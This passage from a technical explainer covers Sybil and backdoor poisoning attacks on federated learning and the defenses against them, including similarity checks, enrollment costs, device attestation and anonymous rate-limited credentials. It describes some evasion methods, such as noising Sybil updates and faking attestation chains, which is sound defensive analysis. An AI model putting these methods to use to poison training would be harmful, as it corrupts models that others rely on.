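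Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough Sybils and a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold on the datasets they tested. They add that the right threshold is hard to find because it depends on the number of honest clients, their data and the features that the server compares. This difficulty is weak protection if identities are easy to create, because the attacker can choose a very low threshold and a very large number of Sybils. According to the team, extra Sybils only make the attack less efficient.

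Plain random noise may also be enough to hide Sybils. In the simulated hospital system of Tertulino and colleagues, FoolsGold stopped identical Sybils even when they made up 60 percent of participants. But when each Sybil added its own noise, the honest hospitals looked more alike than the Sybils did and lost their weight. Rescaling makes this failure worse, because it gives full weight to whichever client looks most distinctive.

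### Similarity checks without a central server

Decentralized learning has no server. Each participant, or node, averages its own model with its neighbors' models and then trains the result on its own data. An attacker can connect only one Sybil to each honest node, so that no honest node has two Sybils to compare. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, found that FoolsGold's success in decentralized learning depended heavily on how the nodes were connected.

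The SybilWall algorithm lets nodes compare clients they are not connected to. In each round, a node sends each neighbor its own model history, which is the sum of all the models it has produced, and the history of one other node it has heard about. It picks that node at random, favoring nearby ones. Each history carries its owner's digital signature, so a Sybil can't alter it to make two honest nodes look like accomplices. The receiving node runs a version of FoolsGold on all the histories it has collected, but averages only its direct neighbors' models with its own, which always gets full weight.

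SybilWall compares whole models instead of updates because a node can't check which model its neighbor started from. A Sybil could train a malicious model, invent a starting point and report the difference between them, which could be almost any vector. A central server doesn't have this problem, because every client starts from the same global model.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest nodes, each with at most eight neighbors. When honest nodes had an average of four connections to Sybils, most of the other rules failed, while FoolsGold and SybilWall were largely unaffected. With one such connection per node, SybilWall was still among the most accurate methods and stopped the label-flipping attack. It only slowed backdoors, which grew stronger throughout training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest ending training as soon as accuracy levels off, before the backdoor becomes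 effective.

Attacks on SybilWall worked better with fewer Sybil connections, so the SybilWall paper concludes that the defense removes the incentive to use Sybils. However, it does not stop a lone attacker. Adding the median or Krum as a further step made backdoors less successful but lowered accuracy.

SybilWall also assumes that creating Sybils gives the attacker no extra computing power. The attacker then can't train a separate model for each Sybil, so the Sybils all send nearly the same one. Douceur assumed the opposite, which is safer when anyone can rent servers. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that a click farm, with its many real devices, would break their assumption, and that noise in unimportant parameters might also defeat SybilWall.

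### Defenses that trust the largest cluster

Many later defenses also compare the directions of updates, but they treat similarity as a sign of honesty, whereas FoolsGold treats it as a sign of an attack. FLAME (2022) groups updates by cosine similarity and discards those outside the selected cluster. It then shortens any remaining update longer than the median length and adds random noise. GShield (2025) finds the largest dense cluster of updates and treats it as honest.

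Both conclusions can be reasonable. Honest clients with similar data send similar updates, and an attacker with only a few clients will stand out. But if 990 copies of one attacker face ten honest clients, the copies form the largest cluster, and a rule that keeps the largest cluster would discard the honest clients. Cluster-based defenses therefore need a limit on the attacker's share of clients. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) explicitly follows FLAME and a similar defense, FreqFed, in assuming that most clients are honest.

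An attacker can beat these defenses while staying well under that limit. Fenaux and colleagues designed a separate attack for each defense they studied, against an image classifier trained by 20 clients. To get past FLAME, each malicious client trains its model to learn the backdoor while keeping its update pointed in the same direction as the honest cluster and long enough to survive the length limit and the noise. Multi-Metrics scores each client by the distance and angle between its update and all the others, and keeps the 30 percent with the best scores. Every score depends on every update, so malicious clients can improve their own scores and worsen those of honest clients.

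The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defense and how often the backdoor then worked. The last two columns show the results with eight malicious clients, before and after the server applied a further cleaning step.

| Defense | Malicious clients needed, of 20 | Backdoor success with that number | With eight | With eight, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% | 13.7% |
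| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% | 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 35.5% |

In the cleaning step, the server retrains the combined model on a small set of trustworthy data, here 2,000 images, or 4 percent of the training set. Fenaux and colleagues reason that an update similar enough to pass the filter can leave only a weak backdoor, which retraining can erase. All three combinations withstood every number of attackers they tried, including when clients held uneven data and on a second, simpler dataset.

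That is the most encouraging result for this family of defenses, but it has limits. The team treats any backdoor that works less than 50 percent of the time as safe, though one that works 35 percent of the time is still a serious flaw. They tested at most eight malicious clients out of 20. They also reused the attacks that had beaten the filters alone, reasoning that these would also work best against the combination, so an attack designed against both stages at once might do better. The server also needs clean data, which operators of federated systems often lack.

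Other attacks avoid detection by making the backdoor interfere less with ordinary training. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents an attack that does this by adjusting the trigger pattern during training, so malicious updates stay statistically close to honest ones. With a quarter of the clients compromised and uneven data, the attack got past Krum, the median, FLAME and FreqFed.

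According to *MARS* (2025), such defenses fail because they rely on general statistics that are only loosely connected to backdoors and that an attacker can imitate. *MARS* instead tries to measure signs of a backdoor in individual neurons. Fenaux and colleagues designed but did not run an attack on it that spreads the backdoor over more parameters.

Uneven data also make Sybils harder to recognize. *FedGuard* (2025) reports that similarity-based defenses become much less effective when clients' data differ strongly, as phone users' data do, or when many clients are malicious. Differences in data help FoolsGold, which needs honest clients to be unlike each other, but hurt defenses that need honest clients to form a cluster.

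Some defenses compare each update with the average of all updates, but late in training this comparison no longer separates honest updates from malicious ones that imitate random noise. By then the average has shrunk to almost nothing and its direction is close to random. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that both kinds of update are then about as likely to point away from the average as toward it.

### When privacy protection hides the evidence

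Similarity checks require the server to see each client's update. But updates can reveal a lot about the client's data, so two common privacy measures make updates less informative.

Under differential privacy, clients or the server add enough random noise to make it hard to infer whether any one person's data was used. Noise added by clients can also hide Sybils. Suppose two Sybils send identical updates of length 1, each with its own random noise of length 10. In a model with many parameters, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the noise lowers the cosine similarity of the two updates from 1 to about 1/101, or 0.01.

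*Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) measured this effect. Without noise, pairs of attackers, pairs of honest clients and mixed pairs had clearly different similarities. With noise, all three kinds had similarities near zero, and their distances overlapped. The paper concludes that the noise undermines the defenses Krum, FLAME, FreqFed and MESAS, because they all depend on those differences.

The server could recover some of the signal by summing each client's updates over many rounds. Over 100 rounds, the identical parts of the two Sybils' updates would add up to a length of 100, while the random noise would partly cancel and also reach about 100, so the similarity between the two totals would rise to about 0.5. This works only if the same Sybils stay for all 100 rounds and keep sending the same thing.

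With secure aggregation, the server receives only enough information to compute the sum of the updates. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each individual update then looks random to the server, but the masks cancel in the sum.

FoolsGold depends on how similar the updates are to each other, which can't be determined from their sum. Suppose the server learns only that three updates add up to (2, 1). They could be (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with two identical clients and one different one. They could also be (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1), no two of which point the same way. No calculation on the total can distinguish these cases. FoolsGold also multiplies each update by a separate weight before adding them, which the server can't do when it has only the sum.

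Fung and colleagues assume that the system does not use secure aggregation, because their defense processes individual updates. The same restriction applies to the clustering defenses, and to Krum, the median and the trimmed mean in their ordinary forms. An operator who wants one of these checks must either let the server see every client's update or build the check into the cryptography.

The second option is practical for simple checks. Fenaux and colleagues note that a cap on update length works well with secure aggregation, because a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within the cap without revealing anything else about it. But the cap limits only each client's contribution, so an attacker with more Sybils still has more influence. In their tests, a single malicious client out of 20 defeated any cap loose enough to allow useful training, and its backdoor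 worked 90 percent of the time. Comparing updates under encryption is harder because it involves every pair of clients. A cohort of 50 has 1,225 pairs, and a cohort of 5,000 has about 12.5 million.

### A premise in place of a number

Unlike Krum and the trimmed mean, FoolsGold does not need a stated maximum number of attackers. Instead, it assumes that Sybils' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do. It also requires at least one honest client to hold correct data for every class the attacker might target. FoolsGold blocked an attack in which 99 percent of the clients were Sybils, a share at which every rule that depends on an honest majority fails.

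An operator could test part of that premise by running a trial with trusted clients, which would show how similar honest updates usually are, at least for that model and population. The other part depends on the Sybils' updates, which the attacker chooses. Tests against identical Sybils are weak evidence of how well the server would do against an attacker who knows that it compares updates. Such an attacker could add noise to the updates, pair Sybils so that their perturbations cancel, or poison only occasionally.

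In an assurance case, FoolsGold can support a claim that simple copying won't work and that an attacker will need more skill or more Sybils to get the same influence. The case still can't treat the number of Sybils as irrelevant, because an attacker who poisons rarely enough to escape detection can use more Sybils to make up for the lost influence.

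## How do enrollment rules and rate limits hold down fake clients?

The number of Sybils an attacker can run depends mainly on what each identity costs. The operator influences that cost through what it requires at enrollment, when it admits a client and gives it a credential. The table lists the main requirements, roughly from cheapest to most expensive for an attacker.

| What the operator requires | What one identity stands for | How an attacker gets another |
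|---|---|---|
| A verified phone number | A SIM card that received a text message | Buy a verification from a vendor |
| A payment or deposit | Money spent or locked up | Spend or lock up more money |
| A key held in a phone's hardware | An installation of the app on a phone | Buy or rent a phone, or have one phone answer for others |
| An institution's credential or contract | An organization that somebody has checked | Deceive or corrupt the checker, or borrow a member's credential |

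None of these stands for a person. Someone with ten phones can pass a phone-based check ten times without breaking any rule.

### What a phone number costs

Many online services text a code to each new user's phone number to make fake accounts harder to create. Vendors get around this by running thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column shows the cost of 22,000 verifications, the number of fakes an attacker needed in an earlier example to make up 10 percent of the phones available one night.

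| Country of the phone number | Average price | 22,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $108,460 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $71,280 |
| United States | $0.26 | $5,720 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $2,200 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $1,760 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules. But an operator benefits from those prices only if it refuses numbers from cheaper countries, since attackers can otherwise buy the cheaper numbers. Prices also vary by platform, from a global average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

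These prices are for social media and commercial platforms, and entering a federated learning system might cost more or less. Buying in bulk could also raise the price, though vendors list millions of verifications for the US and the UK. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At the average US price, a working account would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one if the vendor charged for failures.

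Much of that difference comes from the type of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data showing that they belong to a business messaging provider, and many platforms block them. Numbers on physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's. An operator can make fakes more expensive by rejecting virtual numbers. But one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so the vendor spreads the card's cost over many sales.

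Mozaffari and colleagues assumed that a fake client costs $1, so 251 of them would cost $251. Adding a text-message check would raise the total to about $316 at the US price and about $1,488 at the Japanese price. Both totals are far below the researchers' $20,000 estimate for compromising 200 real clients, so a phone number check alone would still leave fake clients as the cheaper attack.

### Payments, deposits and stakes

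An operator could charge for enrollment or require a refundable deposit. With a $50 deposit, 22,000 fakes would tie up $1.1 million, but the attacker would lose only the deposits on fakes the operator catches. If the operator caught 2 percent, the attacker would lose $22,000, or $1 per fake. The deterrent therefore depends on how well the operator detects fakes, which is the problem the deposit was meant to solve. Few phone owners would put down $50 to help train a keyboard, so the operator can't raise the deposit much without losing honest clients.

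Stakes fit more naturally in open training networks, which let strangers contribute computing power for payment. Bittensor, one such network, pays participants in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. According to Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), its blockchain records every stake and reward. Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, and *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) gives a maximum of 256 participants in each.

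In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a payment system they used on Bittensor to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register to train, without approval or identification. In the published description, validators put up the stake. They score the trainers' updates and risk losing tokens if they behave dishonestly. Trainers have to show useful work.

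A validator scores an update by applying a small step of it to the model and measuring how much the model's error falls on a random sample of text. This doesn't stop someone from registering ten times and submitting the same good update under each name, so Gauntlet assigns each trainer different text in every round and checks whether the update lowers the error more on that text than on a random sample. A trainer who did the assigned work should pass this check most of the time. A copied update should pass about half the time, which brings the trainer's score close to zero.

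The payment formula also discourages splitting hardware among several trainers. Each trainer's share is proportional to the square of its score's margin over the lowest score. Suppose ten graphics processors working as one trainer score 10 points above the lowest, while each working alone scores 1 point above. The single trainer's share is proportional to 100, while the ten separate trainers' shares add up to only 10. This deters someone who wants to earn money, but it may not deter an attacker who wants to damage the model.

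Only the 15 highest-scoring trainers' updates go into the model, each with equal weight. An attacker would need eight of those places for a majority, and each of the eight trainers would have to do enough real training to outscore its competitors. This resembles Douceur's resource test, though it requires far more computing power than a phone has. It shares the weakness that an attacker with more processors can hold more identities.

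Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behavior may escape the scoring, and that one bad update can do harm before the system lowers its sender's score. Each round, validators combined updates from 15 trainers but could fully evaluate only five trainers. All 15 went through quicker checks of timing, format and synchronization. For simplicity, the first version had the validator with the largest stake publish the list of the top 15, so anyone able to put up the largest stake could choose the whole cohort. The run showed that open training can work but did not measure how many Sybils a determined attacker could place in the top 15.

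### Limits per phone

A third option is to require a key that the phone's hardware creates and keeps. This depends on device attestation, a signed statement about the device and its software. But a phone can create many such keys, so the operator also needs to know how many of its clients share a phone. For this purpose, Apple and Google give apps a few limited signals rather than a permanent device identifier.

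| Signal | What the operator learns | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Attest risk count | Approximate number of keys certified for the app on the phone | Last 30 days |
| Apple's DeviceCheck | Two bits that the operator set earlier | Until the operator resets them |
| Google's recent device activity | One of four levels of requests from the app on the phone | Last hour |
| Google's device recall (beta) | Three bits that the operator set earlier | Three years after the last read or write |

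App Attest is Apple's service for checking that requests come from a genuine copy of an app. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes an attack in which one compromised phone answers App Attest checks for many users. To help detect it, Apple's server reports roughly how many keys the phone has had certified for that app in the past 30 days. The operator's server sends Apple a receipt from the phone's attestation and gets back the count in a new receipt, which it can use for the next request. Each receipt has an earliest date for that request. In Apple's example, that date is a month after the receipt's creation, and the receipt expires a month later.

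The count can also rise for legitimate users, because the app must create a new key after it is reinstalled, or after the phone is restored from a backup or passed to another user. The operator therefore can't simply reject every phone with a count above one. If it allowed up to five keys per phone, an attacker could enroll 22,000 fake clients in a month with 4,400 phones. Apple lets the operator set the threshold and recommends basing it on the counts the operator normally sees.

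An answer on Apple's developer forum, in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, describes how a compromised phone can run a genuine copy of the app, produce attestations and pass them to illegitimate copies on other devices. The answer calls the risk count a secondary signal. The count helps detect the attack only if the phone creates many keys. If the phone signs requests for 100 fake clients with one key, the count stays at one. The operator can prevent that by treating each key as one client, however many devices use it.

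DeviceCheck stores two bits per phone on Apple's servers, along with the date they last changed. As Apple's *DCDevice* explains, the operator decides what the bits mean and when to reset them, for instance when someone sells the phone. One bit could mean "already enrolled" and the other "banned". The operator could then limit each phone to one enrollment without learning which phone it was.

Google's equivalent signals come from Play Integrity, a service that lets an app's server check whether a request comes from a genuine app on a certified Android device. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines four levels of recent device activity by how many integrity tokens the app requested on the phone in the past hour. For standard requests, the levels are 10 or fewer, 11 to 25, 26 to 50, and more than 50. For the older "classic" requests, the cutoffs are 5, 10 and 15.

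This can reveal a phone that mass-produces tokens. Google says the practice is common, and its documentation describes abusers generating valid results on real phones and giving them to bots. But an attacker can stay at the lowest level by making ten standard requests an hour, or 240 a day. If one token were enough to enroll a client, a single phone could enroll 22,000 fake clients in about three months.

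Device recall closes that gap. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes three bits per phone that survive reinstalling the app and resetting the phone. The operator could set one bit at enrollment and refuse any phone that already has it set, so 22,000 fakes would need 22,000 phones. It could also use the three bits to count up to seven enrollments before refusing, or to keep separate flags for enrollment and abuse.

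Several details limit how an operator can use device recall:

- After checking a token, the operator has 14 days to use it to change the bits. If it discovers poisoning three weeks later, it has to wait for a new token from the phone before it can set a flag.
- All apps in one developer account share the same three bits, so a company with several apps can't give each its own set.
- Google records only the month and year in which the operator set each bit. It recommends ignoring or resetting old values because phones change hands.
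- Emulators are not supported, and the user's account must have a Google Play license for the app.
- Google allows device recall only for security and for preventing abuse, fraud and unauthorized access. It prohibits using the bits to track people or devices.

Google's example is flagging phones that people repeatedly use to create accounts for abuse, so limiting enrollments seems to fit the rules.

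In *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, Google reports that apps using Play Integrity features have 80 percent less unauthorized use on average than other apps. This is a vendor's comparison of two groups of apps that may differ in other ways, and it doesn't measure how many fake clients get through. Apple is more cautious about its own services, warning in its documentation that no single policy can eliminate fraud and that App Attest can't definitively identify a phone with a compromised operating system.

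Per-phone limits raise the cost of an attack because an emulator or a purchased text message is no longer enough, and the attacker must obtain real phones or defeat the checks. The limits don't restrict how many phones one person can own.

### Credentials from institutions

An attacker can't fake hospitals and banks as easily as phones, and an operator can check each institution against a public register before signing a contract. Tertulino and colleagues tested how much protection this gives in a simulation of ten honest hospitals, which trained a model on 546,028 real admissions to predict deaths.

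About 2 percent of the patients died, so a model could be about 98 percent accurate by predicting that everyone would survive. The team instead measured AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5.

In the hardest test for the robust rules, Sybils joined at round 10 of 50. Each trained the current model on 5,000 real records with the outcomes reversed, using the same procedure as the honest hospitals. The team gave the trimmed mean and Krum the true number of Sybils, or the highest setting the rule allowed. The table shows average AUC at round 50 over three runs.

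| Defense | 5 Sybils (33% of participants) | 10 Sybils (50% of participants) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Cap on update length | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credential check, then plain averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

With ten Sybils, the models scored far below chance under every robust rule because they had learned the reversed outcomes, predicting lower risk for patients who died than for survivors. FoolsGold, however, resisted the attack. The Sybils' shared goal made their updates similar, so FoolsGold gave them less than 4 percent of the total weight in every round.

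Noise can hide Sybils from FoolsGold. In tests of several noise levels, all the Sybils started from one random vector, and each added its own noise, scaled by a factor σ. The expected cosine similarity between two Sybils is then 1 / (1 + σ²), which is 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1.

When the noise in their updates had a σ of 1, five Sybils reduced FoolsGold's AUC to 0.464. Their share of the total weight rose from about one third at round 10 to all of it by round 26. Krum withstood ten such Sybils because their noisy updates were far apart. The median did better than FoolsGold at this noise level but worse with less noise. At a σ of 0.1 or 0.3, ten Sybils left FoolsGold's AUC at 0.893 but reduced the median's to 0.500. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can pick the noise level that defeats it.

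The credential check didn't depend on what the Sybils sent. An authority such as a licensing board first authorizes each hospital. In every round, the hospital posts a short digital fingerprint of its update to a blockchain registry, which accepts fingerprints only from authorized hospitals. The server averages only updates that match an accepted fingerprint. During training, the registry rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted. In the tests with identical Sybils, average AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack.

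As Tertulino and colleagues point out, this result follows from the design, since the server never combines an update that the registry rejected. The experiment confirms that the software enforces the rule, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could obtain a credential.

They also tested attacks by authorized hospitals, again in three runs. When the largest of the ten hospitals reversed its labels, the credential check followed by plain averaging ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480. When the two largest did so, it ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204, an average of 0.411.

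Two hospitals could do so much damage because they were the largest and so had the most weight in the average. In one of the random splits, the largest of the ten hospitals held 105,576 admissions, or 19 percent of the total. When the server used the median after the credential check, AUC was 0.893 with two malicious hospitals, about the same as without an attack. The median gives every hospital equal weight, and two malicious hospitals out of ten is well below the number it can tolerate.

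These results come from a simple setup. All the records came from one hospital system, the model had only 4,225 parameters, and the malicious hospitals used no optimized attack and reported their sizes honestly. Real hospitals would differ more from one another, which usually makes robust rules less reliable.

To get a fake identity in this system, an attacker must deceive or corrupt the authority, and nobody has measured how hard that is. An attacker can also avoid the authority by breaking into an approved hospital and using its credential. Failed attempts to register are free, because the registry's software rejects them before any blockchain fee is due.

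A server could keep Sybils out without the blockchain by checking ordinary digital certificates from the same authority, with negligible cost and delay. The registry's advantage is that every member can audit who joined and which updates the registry accepted. At the prices the team assumed, using it would cost about $28 per round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, or about $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

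### Limits on how often a client contributes

The measures so far limit admission, which is how many identities an attacker can get. An operator can also limit participation, which is how often each identity contributes. An attacker's maximum daily contribution is its number of identities times the daily limit per identity. Ten identities limited to ten contributions each per day have the same maximum as 100 identities limited to one each.

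Enrollment rules and rate limits are each weak without the other. If the operator allows each phone only one identity but doesn't limit how often it contributes, an attacker can have a few phones check in constantly, while honest phones check in only when they are idle and charging. If the operator limits each identity to one contribution a day but lets anyone register, the attacker can register more identities.

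A participation limit also fails to stop attackers if only the client app enforces it. Suppose the keyboard app stores the date of its last contribution and waits 24 hours before checking in again. This saves battery and data on honest phones, but an attacker can remove the waiting period, change the stored date or run several copies of the app with separate storage. Each check-in still looks normal to the server, which can't detect that the client skipped the wait.

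Apple built App Attest to counter altered copies of apps that send valid-looking requests (*Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026). Gauntlet's design assumes that trainers can change their software. Its deadline rule works whatever software a trainer runs, because validators ignore late updates.

The server therefore has to count contributions itself, using a credential that the client can't replace at will. Device attestation can make a limit in the app harder to bypass by showing that the phone runs the unmodified app, but the limit is then only as reliable as the attestation. Keeping the count on the server doesn't require trusting the phone's software, but it still requires a limit on new credentials.

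### Limiting contributions without tracking people

To count a client's contributions, the server normally has to recognize the client each time. When phones train a keyboard model, that would create a record of when each phone was idle and charging. A hospital's participation in a particular study might also be sensitive. Cryptographers have developed credentials that let a server limit contributions without building such a record.

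Privacy Pass is a family of protocols that let a client show it has passed some check, without identifying itself, by spending tokens it obtained earlier. An attester checks the client, an issuer creates the token, and the service the client wants to use accepts it. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ARC* (2025), from the internet standards body IETF, explains that a client can spend each token only once. Limiting each client to three contributions a day therefore means issuing it three tokens a day. The basic protocol doesn't enforce any such limit, so someone on the issuing side has to count the tokens each client receives.

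A rate-limited version adds the counting. According to IETF slides, it gives the attester some information about the client's activity, and its privacy depends on the attester, issuer and service not colluding. The client must also still contact the attester and issuer for every token, which could be a burden in a system with millions of phones.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) avoid that repeated contact. The issuer gives the client one credential, which the client can use a fixed number of times in each context, such as training one model on one day. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies the scheme so that nobody can link one use to another or to the credential's issuance. The design suits federated learning well, but the draft expired in September 2026 without becoming a standard, and the IETF lists it as a dead working-group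 document.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) applies anonymous credentials to federated learning. Each registered client holds a secret tied to its credential. With every update it sends a pseudonym that stays the same within a round but changes in the next, so the servers can't use it to follow the client from round to round. If a client submits two updates in one round, the pseudonyms match and the servers exclude the duplicates. This limits each credential to one update per round, but doesn't limit how many rounds it can join.

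VeilFL splits each update between two servers, so neither sees it whole, and they jointly check that its length is within a cap. Updates over the cap and duplicates count as faults. An honest client can exceed the cap by accident, so the system doesn't identify anyone after a single fault. One committee uncovers a label that links faults by the same credential. A second committee can help reveal the client's registered identity only after a set number of linked faults. In a prototype, creating a submission's extra data took about 2 milliseconds and checking it took about 3.

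| Method | How it limits contributions | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account or key | The server counts each client's contributions | Every time the client took part |
| Basic Privacy Pass | The issuing side decides how many tokens each client gets | How often the client requests tokens, to the issuing side |
| Rate-limited Privacy Pass | The attester applies a limit to each client | Some of the client's activity, to the attester, and more if the parties collude |
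| ARC | The credential works a fixed number of times per context | That the client has a valid credential and is within its limit |
| VeilFL | The servers reject a second update in the same round | That some registered client took part, and its identity after repeated faults |

None of these methods alone hides a client's internet address, so a server could still recognize clients that connect to it directly. Mishra and colleagues note that hiding who took part also requires an anonymous connection.

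Anonymity also makes other defenses harder. FoolsGold tracks each client's update history, so the server must recognize a client from one round to the next, and anonymous credentials prevent that. VeilFL also hides individual updates, so the servers can't compare them within a round. An attacker with 100 valid credentials could send 100 similar poisoned updates in every round, and the servers couldn't link them as long as each stayed under the length cap.

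The protection therefore depends on how the issuer hands out credentials. Mishra and colleagues assume that the issuer allows each registered client only one active credential, and they leave Sybil registration and credential sharing outside their security claims. If an attacker can register 100 clients for the price of 100 text messages, VeilFL will limit each client to one update per round, but the attacker can still submit 100 updates per round.

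## What does device attestation prove about a client?

A key created and stored in a phone's hardware can limit fake clients only if the server can distinguish it from a key an attacker generated on a laptop. The keys themselves look alike, so device attestation adds a signed statement about where the key is stored and what software the phone runs. The signature traces back to a secret held in the phone's hardware.

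### One attestation, step by step

Android's version, key attestation, gives the operator the most detail. It relies on certificates, each of which is a statement about one key, signed with another. Anyone with the signer's public key can check a certificate. Suppose a phone with the keyboard app asks to enroll.

1. The server sends the phone a challenge, a random value it has never used before.
2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's secure hardware and asks it to create a new pair of keys. The hardware protects the private key, so the app can use it but not copy it.
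3. The hardware produces a certificate for the new public key. The certificate contains the challenge, the key's properties and the phone's state at that moment. The hardware signs it with an attestation key that the phone already has.
4. The app sends the server this certificate and the ones above it. Each certificate confirms the key that signed the one below, and the top one, the root certificate, belongs to Google.
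5. The server checks every signature, looks for revoked keys and compares the contents with what it expects.

The challenge prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record one good attestation and submit it again for every fake client.

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the certificates on a separate server, because a compromised phone could approve its own. If the certificate chain ends at any root other than Google's, the operator learns nothing about the hardware. Phones that launched before Android 7.0 can produce similar certificates in software, signed with a key in Android's public source code, so anyone can forge one.

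The operator must also keep its list of roots current. Google scheduled a new root key to start signing in February 2026. Phones that receive their attestation keys online were due to use only that root by April 10, while older phones with factory-installed keys keep using the old one. A server with only the old root on its list would reject genuine newer phones.

The server then checks each certificate against Google's published list of revoked and suspended keys. A key can be listed because someone extracted it from a phone.

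The server must trust only the attestation statement nearest the root of the certificate chain, because an attacker could have written the ones below it. Suppose an attacker has one genuine phone and generates an attested key on it. The attacker can use that key to sign another certificate, for a key on a laptop, and write in it that the laptop's key sits in secure hardware on an unmodified phone. All the signatures in the longer chain are valid, so a server that trusted the added statement would accept the laptop as a genuine phone.

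### What the signed record contains

The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* defines the record's fields. The table lists the fields that matter most to a federated learning operator and the values the operator might require.

| Field | Value to require | What the check excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The value the server just sent | Replayed attestations |
| Security level | Trusted environment or StrongBox | Attestations made in software |
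| Bootloader locked | True | Phones whose owners can install any system |
| Boot state | Verified | Modified operating systems |
| System patch level | A recent month, such as 202609 | Phones with old, publicly known flaws |
| App identity | The keyboard app's name and signing certificate | Other apps and altered copies |

The security level depends on where the key is stored. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of the processor isolated from the main operating system, while StrongBox is a separate secure component. The Android Open Source Project rates both as highly resistant to remote attacks, but rates TEEs as only moderately resistant to direct hardware attacks. An attacker who buys phones to enroll them has unlimited physical access to them, so this difference matters more here than when protecting a phone's owner from malware.

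The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system. When it is locked, each stage of startup checks the next stage's signature before running it. The boot state is Verified if every check passed against the manufacturer's key, SelfSigned if the checks passed against a key the user installed, and Unverified if the bootloader is unlocked.

App identity is weaker evidence. The secure hardware can't determine which app is requesting a key, so Android supplies that information, and the documentation describes the field as reflecting "the Android platform's belief". The app's identity is therefore only as reliable as the operating system, whose boot state the hardware attests. An operator that checked the app's name but ignored the boot state would be relying on an operating system that the attacker might have written.

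After enrollment, the app can sign each model update with the attested key. The server then knows that the update was signed with a key that the genuine app created on that phone, but the signature doesn't show how the app produced the values in the update.

The record also describes the phone only at the time it created the key. If the phone misses six months of security updates, its certificate still shows the old patch level. The operator can require a new key and a new challenge periodically, or even in every round. In its mobile attestation documentation, A-SIT Plus recommends re-attesting with a minimum app version to enforce updates.

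### Play Integrity and App Attest

Play Integrity saves the operator from checking certificates itself. Google evaluates the phone and returns a verdict. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels, which took their current form in May 2025:

- **Basic** means that the check ran on a physical Android device. The bootloader can be unlocked, and Google can't guarantee that the device isn't acting as a proxy for a virtual phone running elsewhere.
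- **Device** also requires a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android.
- **Strong** also requires security updates within the past year for all parts of the system.

The basic level offers little protection against fake clients, since an attacker could place a modified phone in front of many emulators. The device level is a more sensible minimum. The strong level's update requirement keeps out phones with old flaws, but also many honest users whose phones no longer get updates from the manufacturer. Google estimated that this requirement reduced strong verdicts by about 14.5 percent, while its changes to the device level affected about 0.4 percent.

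Excluding honest phones reduces the number of fakes an attacker needs to reach a given share of clients. Suppose the strong level excluded 14.5 percent of the 198,000 honest phones in the earlier example. About 169,000 would remain, and an attacker would need about 18,800 fakes instead of 22,000 to make up 10 percent of the available clients. But each fake would have to come from a recently updated phone, so the stricter rule could still be worthwhile.

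Google also says that Play can use other signals to give a phone a temporary device verdict when hardware-backed signals are unavailable. An operator whose assurance case relies on hardware evidence would therefore do better to check the key attestation certificates itself. Play Integrity also limits an app to 10,000 requests a day by default. Attesting 200,000 phones each night would take at least 20 times that, although developers who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit.

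The GrapheneOS project, which develops a security-focused version of Android, argues that direct key attestation is stronger and more flexible than Play Integrity. GrapheneOS users have a stake in this because apps that rely on Play Integrity often exclude them. But an operator that reads the certificates can indeed admit a phone whose boot state is SelfSigned if the boot key belongs to an alternative system it trusts.

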